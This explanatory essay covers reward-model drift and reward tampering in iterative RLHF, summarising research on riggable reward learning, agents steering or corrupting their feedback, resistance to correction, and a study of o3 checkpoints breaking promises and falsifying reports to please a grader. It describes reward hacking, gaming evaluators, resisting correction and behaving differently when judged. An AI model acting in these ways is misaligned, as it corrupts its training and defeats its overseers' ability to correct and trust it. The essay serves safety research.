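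A changed ranking can be drift or a correction, and only new labels can distinguish them. The most useful pairs to label are those that the old and new reward models rank in opposite orders, because each label then supports exactly one model. If the models disagree on 10% of pairs and judges side with the new model on 60% of those, the new model is 2 percentage points more accurate overall. Labelling only the disagreements takes a tenth of the labels that a random sample would need to cover the same number of disagreements. This check can't find mistakes that both models share, and if the judges like flattery, they will favour a reward model that has drifted towards it.

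## Could an agent gain by steering what its reward model learns?

An agent could in principle gain by making its next reward model easier to get high reward from, if its behaviour affects what that model learns and it plans far enough ahead. Reward drift also happens when the agent has no such motive.

### Choosing whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking is the easier career, so the child can earn 10 under the banker reward but only 1 under the doctor reward. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants to maximise whichever reward it ends up with will ask the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because its choice of parent already determined its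 goal.

To state this generally, let a history h record everything the agent does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process gives to a candidate reward R after that history. An agent that learns its reward and maximises it at the same time chooses the policy π with the highest value of

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

The policy affects this value by changing both what happens and which reward the agent uses to evaluate it. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learned reward, averaged over histories, depends on the policy. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother always produces the banker reward and asking the father always produces the doctor reward.

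A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward, so the agent's history only provides evidence about them. If the child knows its parents agree but not which career they favour, asking either parent only reveals the answer.

A process can also be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The chance of each reward is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent still determines its career, so the process can be influenced.

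Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't change the average of its future beliefs about a fixed fact by choosing how to investigate it. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has the same expected rewards, and therefore the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process, though that process may need a larger set of imagined worlds.

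For the independent parents, the matching process gives a reward of 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor in the world where both say "banker", and 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor in the worlds where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the two possible rewards is the banker reward, as in the original process.

Not every unriggable process is safe. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. The chance of each reward stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and then loses.

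### Worse by every candidate reward

An agent that rigs its reward may accept an outcome that is worse under every reward it might learn. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under both career rewards. Asking her is then worse than asking the father under both the banker reward (9 against 10) and the doctor reward (0 against 1). The child still asks her, because it expects to score 9 under the banker reward if it asks her and only 1 under the doctor reward if it asks the father.

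Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens with an unriggable process. With a riggable one, it happens either for the original candidate rewards or after someone replaces them with suitable others and changes nothing else in the process.

The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The money was worth 10 under the banker reward, and the stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor reward. An agent that asked neither parent used an equal mixture of the two rewards. For comparison, a "counterfactual" agent maximised the reward it would have learned if it had gone straight to the mother, whose answer the researchers treated as correct.

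| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Reward by its own standard | Reward by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

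In the second row, the agent avoids learning. It does best by its own standard if it stays uncertain, because either parent's answer would remove the half-credit it gets for the money.

The counterfactual agent has no such incentive, because nothing it does can change what the mother would have said. But its designers must specify in advance what counts as asking and who counts as the mother. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Retraining a reward model on new human judgements is usually a process of this kind.

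### Tampering with feedback

A policy that writes padded summaries because its reward model overrates them is exploiting an existing error, but if it persuades the judges that padding is good, it is tampering with the feedback. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. An agent might rewrite the reward program, corrupt its inputs or influence the feedback used to train it. In one of their hypothetical examples, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it asks its user a leading question that makes "rocks" the likely answer.

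In their main example, an agent carries rocks and diamonds to a goal area. It can visit an expert, who reports correctly what each item is worth, or a fool, who approves of everything. The reward model treats either one's feedback as correct. Suppose a diamond is worth +1 and a rock −1, and the agent can deliver one diamond and two rocks. After visiting the expert, it can earn a learned reward of 1 by delivering only the diamond. After visiting the fool, it can earn a learned reward of 3 by delivering all three items, although the true reward is −1. An agent that maximises its eventual learned reward therefore visits the fool.

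Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. The agent judges every plan by its current reward, even if it expects the reward to change. If Θₜ stands for the reward model's parameters at time t and Sₜ for the situation then, an agent planning at time k replaces the first of these sums with the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

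If the current reward model has the correct values, it now gives −1 to the plan to visit the fool and deliver everything, and 1 to delivering only the diamond, so the agent no longer gains by changing its reward.

But the agent may now resist changes to its reward. If it predicts that its later actions will follow a new reward, it will usually expect those actions to score badly under the current one. In a version of the example where the expert and the fool both chase the agent, it runs from both. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if all its later actions would follow the current reward. Such an agent has no reason to seek or prevent feedback, and it accepts a correction when one arrives.

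Relabelling, as in *PEBBLE*, comes close to this because the agent learns from old and new behaviour scored by the current reward model. Everitt and colleagues warn against a similar-looking design in which the agent learns to predict the rewards it will receive. If tampering has ever inflated the agent's reward, an accurate prediction will make tampering attractive.

### Would the agent protect the correction process?

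An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward has no reason to keep the correction process working. Everitt and colleagues note that it would walk across the controls that set its own reward if they lay on the shortest route. It also wouldn't repair a broken channel through which its user could correct it. A developer could penalise such damage in the current reward, but would have to foresee what kinds could occur.

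The current reward may also be wrong. If it favours rocks, the agent has no reason to look for the expert, so it gathers rocks until it meets the expert by chance. If it meets the fool first, it will adopt the fool's values.

An agent that treats feedback as evidence about a fixed true reward would have reason to consult the expert and keep the feedback channel intact. This is a form of uninfluenceable learning, but it requires a correct model of how feedback relates to the true reward. If the designer tells the agent that the expert and the fool are equally reliable, it may ask both and average their answers. It may also ignore a correction it wrongly considers uninformative, or press people for information in ways they dislike.

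### When does foresight help?

Armstrong and colleagues give reasons to fear an agent that foresees changes in its reward, but *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* recommends that policies take retraining into account. The main difference is that a fixed utility function determines every label in the second paper, whatever the policy does, while the agent in Armstrong and colleagues' career example chooses whose answer will define its reward.

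Suppose an honest answer is worth 3 points and a flattering answer is worth 1. The reward model always scores the honest answer correctly. The table shows what happens if judges label the flattering answer correctly and if the flattery fools them, assuming the retrained model reproduces their labels.

| Judges' label for flattery | Score now | Score after retraining | Policy that ignores retraining | Policy that foresees retraining |
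|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 5 | 1 | Flatters | Answers honestly |
| 4 (fooled) | 2 | 4 | Answers honestly | Flatters |

Foreseeing retraining protects a policy from a temporary error in the reward model if the labels are correct, but gives it a reason to inflate the labels if it can. If U is the true reward and b is the amount by which a response inflates its own label, a policy that foresees retraining maximises the average of U + b, minus any KL penalty. It maximises the average of U only if b is zero or the same for every response.

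A policy that ignores future retraining has only limited protection against learning to flatter when flattery fools the judges. If 1% of its answers are flattering and judges label 500 random answers, about five of those will be flattering. After retraining on the judges' mistaken labels, the reward model will score flattery at 4, and the policy will move towards it without having planned to. A policy that anticipates retraining can seek out flattery sooner.

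Gauthier and colleagues make a case for foresight, but their appendix describes sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overestimating the policy. Their experiments can't test what happens when a policy corrupts its labels, because a fixed function or a frozen language model defines the true preferences throughout. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make the opposite assumption in *REALab*, a platform they built for studying agents that can corrupt the process that produces their feedback.

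Foresight isn't always harmful when the learning process is riggable. In Gauthier and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the slope of the learned reward depended on the policy, so the process is riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition. Yet the policy with foresight came close to the best true utility. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions assess the learning process, not the resulting behaviour.

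Correct labels are also not enough if the agent can control which behaviour the judges see. In the padding example, the early reward model scored the padded summary at 3 and the best early summary at 2. An agent that could tell which summaries would go to judges could write good ones for them and padded ones the rest of the time. Every label would be correct, but the reward model would keep overrating padding. The agent would gain a point on each padded summary, while the true reward fell from 2 to −6.

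This resembles the grid agent that avoids asking its parents. Gauthier and colleagues' analysis rules it out because the same behaviour earns the score and supplies the training data. Developers can approximate that condition by labelling random samples of the policy's ordinary output, provided the policy can't tell which samples will be labelled.

### Does ordinary training reward steering?

Algorithms such as PPO hold the reward model fixed within a retraining round, so ordinary training gives the policy no direct reward for steering what the reward model learns. A policy that learned to pursue reward in this setting might not care about later rounds. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the current task or conversation. Such an AI would have no reason to accept a lower score now in exchange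 for a more lenient reward model later.

This protection is weaker if the agent learns its goal during the episode. Suppose an assistant asks its user what to do, and a grader then scores the result against the user's answer. A leading question that gets the user to give an easier goal would raise the score within the same episode, so ordinary training would reinforce asking such questions.

Selection between training runs could also favour steering. Suppose one run ends with an honest policy that scores 3, and another ends with a flattering policy that scores 4 because its reward model is lenient. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring run will choose the flattering policy, even if neither policy planned beyond its current episode.

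### Evidence from a training run

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether language models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what the grader and the leadership preferred but not how AI models behaved.

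In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with about 300 trials per figure.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewarded task completion | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
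| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before this fine-tuning. The large difference therefore arose mostly because the copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty became much more honest. In a second test, where models could falsify reports, the difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

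The late checkpoint might simply have been better at absorbing the documents. Højmark and colleagues addressed this possibility with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the conflict didn't involve the grader. This suggests that the trend was specific to the grader, although the trend was weak or uncertain on some tests.

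Training that rewards cheating seems to have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to pass coding tests by editing them. On one style choice, the original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points.

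The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. They show models trying to satisfy a grader, not to change one. The documents determined what the grader rewarded, and the models had no opportunity to influence its later training. To steer the grader across rounds of training, a model would also have to expect its current answers to affect the next grader, and care about the rewards that grader would give.

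Researchers could test for this with the same method, by teaching one copy of a model that developers will retrain the grader on its answers, and another copy that the grader will never change. They could then offer both copies a response that scores lower now but would make the retrained grader more lenient. If the first copy chose it more often, that would be evidence of steering.

The existing results are more directly relevant to agents that hide behaviour from judges. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking agent can earn high reward throughout training if it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, so training has nothing to penalise. If the agent also detects when judges will label its answers, those answers may not represent what it does elsewhere. Retraining on them would then make the reward model more accurate only on the agent's behaviour when it detects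 that it will be judged.
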